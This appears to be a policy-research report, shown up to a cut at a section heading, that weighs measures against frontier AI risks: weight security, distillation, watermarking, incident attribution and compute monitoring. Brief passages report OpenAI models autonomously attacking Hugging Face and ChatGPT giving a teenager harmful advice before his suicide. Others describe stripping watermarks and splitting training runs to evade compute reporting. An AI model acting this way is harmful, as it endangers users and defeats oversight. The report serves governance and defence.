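# Which technical measures reduce frontier AI risks: the evidence on model theft, provenance, harm attribution and compute monitoring

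## The four problems and what it means for a measure to work

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They write text and software, interpret images and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. The same abilities help people who want to break into computer networks, produce convincing fakes or develop weapons. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many technical measures to limit the damage. Some protect models from theft and copying. Others trace content and models to their source, trace harms to their causes, or monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and what for. Specialists disagree about which of these measures work, and often use "work" to mean different things.

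### Models, weights, chips and data centres

Developers train a model with software that feeds text, images and other data into a neural network, a large mathematical function, and adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored as files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

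Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Customers type into an app or send requests from their own software, and the model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore see how people use the model and can block accounts. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Users can run these open-weight models wherever they like, and nobody can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

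Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, though Google and others design their own. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Some developers own data centres, and many rent space in them from cloud companies. Chip designers, data-centre owners, the customers who rent from them and the governments that restrict exports each have some control over compute.

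### Four problems

Model leakage is any unauthorised loss of a model. A thief may steal the weights, or an insider may release them. Two other routes require only the ability to query the model. In model extraction, an attacker recovers weights or internal details from the answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation counts as leakage only when the owner of the original model has not agreed to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, US agencies were accusing six China-based firms of distilling Claude and three rival model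 families, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

People also meet content and models whose origin they cannot establish. A finance clerk hears the chief executive's voice on the telephone, asking for an urgent transfer. Criminals use cloned voices in just this way, as ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports, and many of the tools for making fakes are cheap, need no expertise and leave the user anonymous. Provenance means where something came from. Content provenance concerns texts, images and recordings; model provenance concerns which earlier model a developer built on. Several tools serve these ends:

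- A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer places in a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later.
- Signed metadata is a record of origin that travels with a file under a cryptographic signature, as in the C2PA standard.
- A model fingerprint is a trait, natural or planted, by which an investigator can recognise a model or its descendants.

Harm attribution means establishing which model, component, developer or user caused a given harm. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. The public learned the source only days later, when OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Even when the model is known, the cause can be unclear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum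 and colleagues, 2026) cites the death by suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. An investigator of such a case knows which product was involved, but still has to work out what the model's training, its safeguards and the many conversations each contributed. Tracing a harm back to the training data is harder still, because researchers do not fully understand how particular training examples produce bad behaviour (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*).

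Finally, chips can do consequential work without outsiders knowing. Compute monitoring means finding out who holds AI chips, where the chips are and what their users do with them. One part of it, workload classification, uses outside signals such as the pattern of processor use to tell whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above a certain size. A developer who wanted to escape such a rule could divide the run among several accounts, cloud companies or data centres, or add noise to the way the chips work. Reuel and colleagues list both tricks as unsolved difficulties. Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. This protects legitimate secrets but may further limit what the operator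 can see.

### How the problems connect

As long as a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who takes the weights avoids both and, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out, can run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial version. Anthropic considers distilled copies unlikely to keep the original's safeguards either. This prediction comes from a competitor of the firms accused of distillation, without test results on the copies, but the reasoning is plausible, because someone who copies a model for its coding ability has little reason to copy its refusals too.

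Theft in turn makes attribution harder. OpenAI could explain the Hugging Face attack because the models were its own and it was testing them. Had a stranger run a stolen copy on rented chips, no developer would have had the records. Investigators would have had to start from traces on the victim's machines, a fingerprint in the model if they could obtain it, or the files of whoever rented out the chips. If neither the content nor the model can be traced to a source, attribution depends entirely on the victim's traces and the chip owner's files.

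Compute matters because a stolen model still needs chips to run, and training a distilled one also takes chips. Anthropic, which supports export controls, therefore argues that restricting access to chips also limits illicit distillation. This argument is stronger for training a large model than for running one, which takes far fewer chips. Securing a model's weights doesn't stop other developers from publishing theirs, so if open-weight models stay months behind the frontier, security delays the spread of similar capabilities by roughly that long.

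### Three questions in the word "effective"

Calling a measure effective can mean that people can build and run it, that it withstands someone trying to defeat it, or that it reduces harm. A measure that meets one of these standards may not meet the next. Systems engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation, because a system can meet its specification and still be the wrong one for the problem. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) expresses the two as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

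Whether people can build and run a measure depends on its maturity and its implementability. Maturity is how far the measure has come from an idea to something tested and working at scale. Implementability is whether those who would have to apply it can do so with the equipment, staff, money and legal powers they have. Tools against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, such as detectors, watermarks and metadata standards, are more mature than they are implementable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the science as comparatively mature and names standardisation and adoption as the main barrier. Workload classification has roughly the opposite problem. Cloud companies already collect a good deal of high-level data on their customers and workloads, as Reuel and colleagues note, but it is an open question whether anyone can turn those data into a reliable classifier. More research would help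 with that, but it would do little to get platforms to install detectors that already exist.

Security measures can also be hard to implement because they take time and staff from other work. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security tasks and strictly limited the use of its development computers. Laboratories also need some information they cannot buy. Experts cited by ProtoThema want closer co-operation with the US government because it holds classified intelligence on what foreign attackers can do.

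Whether a measure works depends on the threat model, which specifies the attacker it should stop and that attacker's means and aims. In December 2026, two people familiar with security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that both companies rated at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. The scale runs from stopping amateur attackers (SL1) to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). According to ProtoThema, the rating means the companies' defences can withstand conventional cyberattacks but are inadequate against espionage by technically advanced states. The rating describes exposure to theft, and ynet adds that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

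Harm reduction is the hardest of the three to show, because most of the measures at issue produce information. The information from a watermark detector, an incident file or a chip register reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, that documentation does not reduce risk directly, and that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction. A monitoring system could be accurate and hard to fool but still prevent nothing if its alarms went to an office without the power to intervene.

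### One watermark, two verdicts

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing among likely candidates. To add a simple watermark, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step and, without readers noticing, nudges the choice towards one of them. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favoured half. In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 would come from that half, give or take 7 or so, and a count of 140 would almost never happen by chance. Watermarks for pictures and sound use other signals, but their detectors also look for a pattern that is very unlikely to arise by chance.

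Two people can agree on the facts about an image watermark and disagree about whether it works, because they have different threat models. An engineer at a social network who wants to label pictures from a popular image generator can fairly say that the watermark works if most users upload their pictures unaltered and the detector is cheap to run and rarely wrong. A fraud investigator can fairly say that it fails, because she deals with people who intend to deceive. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that simple editing or compression can remove or distort the signal. A careful fraudster can also choose a generator that never adds a watermark.

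The investigator might even reduce harm more than the engineer does. Labels may do little to change what viewers believe or share, and if so, the engineer's system prevents little harm even when it runs smoothly. The investigator, meanwhile, may solve some cases because some fraudsters are careless. The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes the investigator's view of watermarks and compares them with fingerprinting in forensic science, which is useful even though people can evade it.

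Some disagreement remains after this sorting. The 2026 Singapore Consensus names standardisation and integration into applications as the largest barrier to the impact of content-tracing tools. Reuel and colleagues find it unclear whether current watermarks can do what policymakers want or will keep working as AI improves, and they call for further technical advances. These views can both be true, but the first favours funding standards and integration, while the second favours funding technical research. The choice between them would depend on how much of the harm comes from people who try to evade detection, which a laboratory test of the watermark cannot show.

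### What each kind of evidence can answer

Laws, codes and policy proposals show which measures governments want and whom they expect to act, but a legal requirement doesn't prove that anyone can meet it. Surveys of specialists address all three questions and are most useful where nobody has measured anything, but they record only what the specialists expect. Readiness assessments grade how far a security standard or verification plan has progressed and identify what it still lacks, so they help show whether people can build and run a measure.

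Mathematical proofs can show whether a measure could withstand attack at all under stated assumptions. If a proof shows that a certain kind of attacker can always erase a watermark, then no watermark can resist that attacker, though real attackers may not be of that kind. Experiments test whether a measure runs and whether it withstands the attacks that researchers thought to try. Audits and outside observation examine measures in use, and can catch failures that no experiment would, such as a company promising a label and not applying it.

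Documented cases of theft, smuggling and misuse are the most direct evidence about harm. But they are a skewed sample, because they leave out thefts that nobody noticed and most attacks that a defence stopped.

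## What laws, codes and policy proposals ask for

The wording of a policy text shows what its drafters thought possible. Drafters who trust a technique can write it into the rule, while those who don't tend to specify the result they want and leave the method to companies or researchers.

### A count of 831 mitigations

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) compared 13 widely discussed frameworks from 2023 to 2025. These include guidance from the US standards agency NIST, a draft of an EU code and SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law. The researchers extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less damaging, and sorted all but 16 into 23 subcategories.

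Model and infrastructure security accounts for 32 mitigations, from 11 of the 13 documents. Content safety controls, which include detecting and labelling AI-generated material, account for 22, from six documents. Incident reporting accounts for 30, from 11 documents. These three categories make up about a tenth of the total, while testing and auditing has 127 mitigations. Compute monitoring has no subcategory, so any mitigation concerning chips had to be classified under another heading.

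The number of mitigations partly reflects how finely each document divides its advice. NIST's document supplied 203 and a British government paper 170, but the EU draft only 16. The number of documents that recommend a measure is a better guide to agreement. By that count, the drafters largely agree on securing models and reporting incidents, but much less on labelling content. The choice of texts probably explains part of the gap on compute monitoring. Most address companies that build or deploy AI, but cloud companies, chip makers and export-control agencies hold much of the power to monitor chips.

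Four of the 13 texts do not link any of their mitigations to risks: the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, a paper on evidence-based AI policy by Casper and colleagues, and SB 1047. These four supplied only 71 of the 831 mitigations, but without a stated risk, it is unclear what a test of those mitigations should measure. Saeri and colleagues also found that authors use terms such as "red teaming" for different activities carried out by different people, so some texts that appear to agree may be recommending different things. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the effectiveness or cost of any mitigation.

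### Why problems stay open

In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems in frontier AI risk management into three classes, each needing a different remedy: scientists have not reached a consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people have not implemented a measure that everyone agrees on.

The conflict with established risk management is the least obvious of the three. Safety standards for ordinary products start from the intended use and foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. A developer can therefore follow the standard procedure conscientiously and still miss an important use.

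The review takes a safety perspective, focused on harm to people, and does not cover the security of model weights. It also cautions that a field with few listed problems may be one that researchers have barely explored, so a short list does not show that the field is mature.

### Protecting models from theft and copying

The main policy texts phrase their demands in four ways. Some require an outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and leave the method open. Others require a technique, such as a digital signature. European rules often refer to the "state of the art", which ties a duty to the best methods available at the time, so the duty becomes stricter as the field improves. Research agendas only list what scientists should find out.

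European law on model leakage mostly requires outcomes. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, did not change those dates, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

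A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, explains what "adequate" means. Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), reproduces its commitments. Signatories promise enough protection to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. Each sets a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects. The Code's appendices list defences such as encrypting stored weights and, where feasible, confidential computing. A company may use an alternative if it explains how that achieves the same objective.

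The Code requires companies to describe how far their defences match outside guidance such as RAND's but does not require any particular RAND level, so two signatories could both comply while preparing for very different attackers.

The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little dangerous capability by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, companies may stop protecting models that they had to guard a year earlier. The exemption makes much more sense as a way to slow the spread of dangerous abilities than as a way to protect trade secrets. It also departs from ordinary product safety, where a manufacturer must reduce a risk to an acceptable level whether or not a rival sells something riskier.

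California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by outsiders or their own staff. It sets no minimum level of security. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach from the start of 2027. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a company follows its published plan, but a company with a weak plan can pass with weak security.

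The Code's security commitment does not mention distillation. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 treats it as a subject for research. Some researchers have proposed changing how a model selects words so that its answers make poor training data, but no current method stops unwanted distillation at scale without making the model considerably worse for legitimate customers. The *Consensus* recommends further work on this problem and on access systems that detect distillation attempts.

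### Marking content and tracing models

European rules go into the most technical detail on content marking. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market a grace period that ended on 2 December.

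A second voluntary code, published in June 2026, sets out technical measures for meeting the four requirements. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The experts concluded that no single technique can yet meet all four requirements. The code therefore expects at least two layers of marking for most content, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). The provider attaches signed, time-stamped metadata stating that AI made or altered the file, and places an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. A screenshot discards the metadata but may leave the watermark intact.

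IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for news media, notes that the code never names C2PA but says no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata. IPTC has some stake in the question because it publishes metadata standards of its own. If IPTC is right, the code in effect requires C2PA, though it appears to specify only what the metadata must do.

Ordinary text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a single layer there. DLA Piper notes that text watermarks are less reliable, particularly in short passages, and that providers may restrict the detector to verified experts. For other content, providers must offer a detector, normally free of charge. At present, a fact-checker tracing a picture's origin has to upload it to one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a common way of sending such queries to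 the right detector, or a readable sign in the content showing which detector to use. The code sets this deadline even though the standards do not yet exist, except for signed metadata.

Signatories must also make their marks withstand ordinary handling, such as screenshots, and deliberate removal. The law firm Slaughter and May doubts that the code gives much assurance about what happens on social media, because it only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata. Organisations that publish the content have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, except text for which a person or company has taken editorial responsibility after human review.

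China requires more of platforms. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and a hidden record in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell users whether a file is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

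All these rules concern content. The main text on tracing models is again the *Singapore Consensus*, which lists responses planted in a model to identify it, recognisable habits in its writing and watermarks in its weights. How well these marks survive further training is still a research question.

### Tracing harms to their causes

No text in this comparison prescribes a method for attributing harm. The laws and codes call for reports from developers, and the general-purpose AI Code is the most demanding. After a serious incident, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office the chain of events, the model involved and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The signatory need only provide this information to the best of its knowledge, and it may omit the root cause from its first report. The final report is due within 60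 days of the incident's resolution.

A company must submit its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company may never learn of harm done with a stolen copy, in which case it never has to report it. The rule therefore works best where harm is already fairly easy to attribute.

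California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", whose international principles would cover disclosure of incidents and risks, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). None of these principles is specifically about model theft, marking AI content or chips.

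The *Singapore Consensus* calls for research on attribution. Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples exist, but they still need to become more efficient and handle larger models. It also calls for infrastructure to log what AI agents do, and compares shared incident records to the accident data that rival aircraft makers exchange. Competitors have a reason to share these records because each can learn from the others' failures.

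### Monitoring compute

The AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Both rules rely on developers to add up and declare their own compute, with no outside measurement required, so a developer who wanted to hide a training run would not have to defeat any technical measure.

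US export rules also apply to the owners of chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on advanced American chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, operators need to know who their customers really are, mainly by checking identities and company ownership. They do not need to classify workloads.

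The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring advanced chips to have a means of location verification before export. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement, which could be met with any techniques that are feasible and appropriate at the time of enactment. Exporters would have to report chips found in the wrong place.

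The *Singapore Consensus* is more cautious about what chips can reveal. It describes hardware mechanisms that could show who is running what, where and how much, but lists their efficient design and integration into data centres as work still to be done. It also treats tracking chips, including smuggled ones, as a matter for research and intelligence gathering.

### The demands side by side

| Problem | Text and status | Demand | Kind of demand |
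|---|---|---|---|
| Model leakage | EU general-purpose AI Code (voluntary) | Keep risks from theft and unauthorised access or release acceptable | Outcome |
| Model leakage | Same Code, appendices | Encrypt stored weights, or justify an alternative | Technique, replaceable |
| Model leakage | California SB 53 (law) | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights | Outcome: a published account |
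| Model leakage | *Singapore Consensus* (research agenda) | Find ways to resist unwanted distillation | Research |
| Provenance | EU AI Act, Article 50 (law) | Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable marks | Outcome, limited by the state of the art |
| Provenance | EU marking code (voluntary) | Signed metadata and a watermark on most content | Technique |
| Provenance | EU marking code (voluntary) | Interoperable watermark detection by February 2027 | Outcome |
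| Provenance | China's labelling measures (law) | Visible labels and metadata; watermarks encouraged | Technique |
| Provenance | *Singapore Consensus* (research agenda) | Identify models after modification | Research |
| Harm attribution | EU general-purpose AI Code (voluntary) | Analyse the root cause of serious incidents | Outcome |
| Harm attribution | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (laws) | Report critical safety incidents on time | Outcome: a report |
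| Harm attribution | UK Manchester Compact (proposal) | Disclose risks and incidents | Outcome, in principle |
| Harm attribution | *Singapore Consensus* (research agenda) | Trace behaviour to training data; build logging systems | Research |
| Compute | EU AI Act (law) | Notify the Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP | Outcome: a notification |
| Compute | US rule of November 2026 (law) | Obtain a licence where chips serve Chinese companies | Outcome |
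| Compute | Chip Security Act (bill) | Location verification in exported chips | Technique, method left open |
| Compute | *Singapore Consensus* (research agenda) | Develop hardware mechanisms and chip tracking | Research |

The texts mostly prescribe outcomes where techniques are immature. They name encryption, signatures and metadata, which engineers have used for decades in other settings. The general-purpose AI Code asks companies to identify the root cause of an incident to the best of their knowledge, though investigators often have no reliable method for finding it. Confidential computing falls between these in maturity, and the Code asks for it "where feasible".

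The marking code and the chip bill contain the exceptions. Providers who sign the code must mark free-form text even though text watermarks may be unreliable, and they have accepted a deadline for interoperable detection before the standards exist. The Chip Security Act would also set a deadline before the method is chosen. Drafters may do this on purpose, since a deadline can push companies to finish a standard that none of them would pay for alone. But a deadline can also produce a measure that satisfies the rule and fails against anyone who tries to evade it.

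Requiring an outcome rather than a technique also changes who bears the uncertainty. A regulator can quickly check whether a file carries signed metadata, but that provides little evidence about whether deception has fallen. A requirement to keep risk "acceptable" is closer to what the public cares about, but the company has to work out what "acceptable" means, and the regulator may lack the evidence to challenge its interpretation.

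Commentators disagree about whether the marking code requires layering. Tech Policy Press stresses that the code prescribes no single technical solution and says it encourages layering, while DLA Piper describes two mandated layers. Both readings are defensible, because companies that sign the code commit to the layers, but those that don't can try to satisfy Article 50 another way.

### Differences and real conflicts

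Many of the differing positions are compatible. The US licensing rule is meant to control Chinese companies' access to computing power, while Europe's marking duty is meant to protect people who might mistake synthetic content for real. China requires platforms to look for marks and Europe only encourages them to preserve marks, but a company can follow both sets of rules with one product. The *Singapore Consensus* calls marking techniques imperfect, which does not contradict the AI Act because the Act requires only what is technically feasible.

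The compute thresholds are harder to reconcile. The European and Californian laws both use compute to identify models that need special care, but a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

Europe's general-purpose AI Code and California's law also differ on theft. The Code calls for a report within five days if weights are lost in a serious breach. The Californian law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's model and nobody had been hurt so far, the company would have to report the theft under the Code but not, on that ground alone, under the Californian law. Experiments could not resolve this difference, because the drafters disagree about whether losing control of a model is already a harm or only a step towards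 one.

European texts differ on the legal effect of signing the marking code. The European Commission (2026) presents the code as a legally certain way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". But the Digital Omnibus states that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, so a signatory whose watermarks fail could still have to defend itself. Companies that break the marking duty face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

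## What surveys of specialists show

Nobody has quantified how much most of these measures reduce harm, so several research groups have asked specialists what they expect. Jonas Schuett and others published an early survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. It covered companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work. Three later surveys touch on model theft, provenance, harm attribution and compute, among many other topics.

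Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks. They thought the 2023 survey dealt with AGI too broadly and gave too little detail because it collected ratings without reasons, so they also invited written comments and received about 120 pages. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which technical problems matter most and where extra money would help. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked how to set the thresholds above which a model needs more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, including thresholds based on training compute.

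| Survey | Answered / invited | What respondents rated | Treatment of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 / 303 | Whether 27 measures would reduce four risks | Told to assume that it goes well |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 / 515 | The importance of 105 research areas, and what $10 million would achieve in two years | Part of the question |
| Schuett and colleagues | 166 / 379 | 98 statements about thresholds | Part of the question |

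### Who answered

Few respondents would have to apply the measures. People in industry made up 17 per cent of those Uuk and colleagues invited but only 8 per cent (six people) of those who replied. Only one of O'Brien's respondents reported working mainly for a government. The shares were higher in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, where about a fifth of respondents came from the private sector and a quarter from the public sector. Engineers at AI companies and data centre managers know how many staff a new control would need and how much delay it would cause, so the surveys are weakest on how practical the measures are to implement.

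The surveys also come from a fairly small circle of researchers. Schuett and one of Uuk's co-authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI. O'Brien and colleagues thank that co-author for advice, and they drew on the 2023 survey when designing their own. Three of the Uuk survey's six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though these links don't make the answers wrong.

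One research area in O'Brien's survey covers defences against model extraction. Four people rated its importance, at an average of 3.00 out of 5, and it came 73rd of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. All the answers date from before mid-March 2025. Specialists might well rate such defences higher now that Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation, which, like model extraction, works through queries.

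Even a large, current survey could not show how much a measure reduces harm. Specialists might answer "strongly agree" both for a measure that cuts a risk by 5% and for one that cuts it by half. Ratings are more useful for finding out whether specialists doubt that a measure can be built, that it would help, or that anyone will pay for it.

### Securing models against theft

Uuk and colleagues found only moderate support for "advanced information security". The table shows the percentage of all 76 respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each risk. In customer screening, a provider checks who its users are.

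| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Harm to democratic processes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Customer screening | 62 | 53 | 70 | 39 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 |
| Registration of large training runs in advance | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 |

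Information security ranked between 17th and 23rd of the 27 measures, depending on the risk. The pattern across risks makes sense, because someone who steals a model's weights might use them to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon, but there is little reason to think that better security would make a model less biased.

Information security's low ranking partly reflects a lack of knowledge. Between 21 and 25 per cent of respondents answered "I don't know" about it, among the highest shares for any measure. Respondents rated every measure against all four risks, whatever their own field, and a specialist in elections or discrimination may reasonably have no opinion on protecting weights. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 16 people answered "I don't know", and 50 of the other 60 (83 per cent) agreed that security would help. For registration of training runs,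 only eight people answered "I don't know" about the same risks, and just 35 of the other 68 agreed that it would help, so the doubt there was about the measure itself.

O'Brien and colleagues' results seem to contradict Uuk's on feasibility. At least 91 per cent of Uuk's respondents considered each of the 27 measures, including information security, technically feasible. O'Brien's respondents rated several kinds of security as important but were much less confident about progress. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. The importance score measures agreement that solving a problem and applying the solution would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability score measures agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable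 advances.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Hardware-integrated monitoring | 3.57 | 3.50 | 6–7 |
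| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from what the questions asked. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Respondents could choose "not feasible" if they thought the science or technology was too immature for robust use. The feasibility figures therefore show that few respondents saw this immaturity as a barrier, and they probably include some who had no view. The figures are little evidence of cost or disruption, because respondents who had been told to assume good execution had no need to weigh a drawback like Anthropic's reported training delay.

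O'Brien's respondents had to consider the remaining work and what a particular sum would buy. The same expert could, without contradiction, tell Uuk that companies know how to secure their weights and tell O'Brien that $10 million would make little difference. Engineers may understand how to restrict access to a file, but a large AI company would have to apply the restriction to every machine, employee and piece of research software that touches the weights, and keep it working as those change.

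A low tractability score is also ambiguous. A rater may think that a problem is too hard, that it needs far more than $10 million, or that the research is largely finished and companies just need to apply it. O'Brien and colleagues favour the second explanation and recommend coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million and lasting two to five years for supply-chain security, confidential computing and similar work. The scores are consistent with that recommendation, but also with the other two explanations, which would justify quite different spending.

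Only four people rated access control and weight security, so changing one person's score by one point moves the average by 0.25. O'Brien and colleagues invited people who had published on each subject and asked them to rate the fields they knew, so many were probably judging their own specialism. That gave them a reason to call it important and less reason to doubt that extra money would help, which makes the middling tractability scores somewhat more persuasive than the high importance scores.

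### Disagreement over data centres and hardware

O'Brien and colleagues also published the variance of the ratings, which measures how far the ratings spread around their average. The variance, averaged over importance and tractability, was 2.21 for data-centre security and 1.93 for hardware-integrated monitoring, compared with 0.47 for monitoring AI agents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that experts may fundamentally disagree about how to proceed on hardware and infrastructure.

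The groups are so small that readers can nearly work out the individual answers from the published averages and variances. Seven people rated the importance of data-centre security, with an average of 4.14 and a variance of 2.14. Only two sets of whole-number ratings produce those figures: five 5s and two 2s, or four 5s, two 4s and one 1. So five or six of the seven agreed that data-centre security matters, and the other one or two disagreed. In the second case, removing the rating of 1 would cut the variance from 2.14 to 0.27.

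The same seven people were more evenly divided over whether $10 million would bring significant advances. Their average of 3.43 and variance of 2.29 again allow only two sets of ratings, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, so three or four people thought it would and two or three thought it wouldn't. Most of the disagreement over data centres was therefore about what a fairly small research grant could achieve.

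Three or four of the seven raters agreed that work on hardware-integrated monitoring would significantly reduce severe harm, two were neutral, and one or two disagreed. O'Brien and colleagues described this area to respondents mainly as protection against theft and tampering, using seals, secure counters and logs that survive an attack. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the value of using chips to check who is training a large model, although some of the same equipment might serve both purposes.

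### Tracing content and harms

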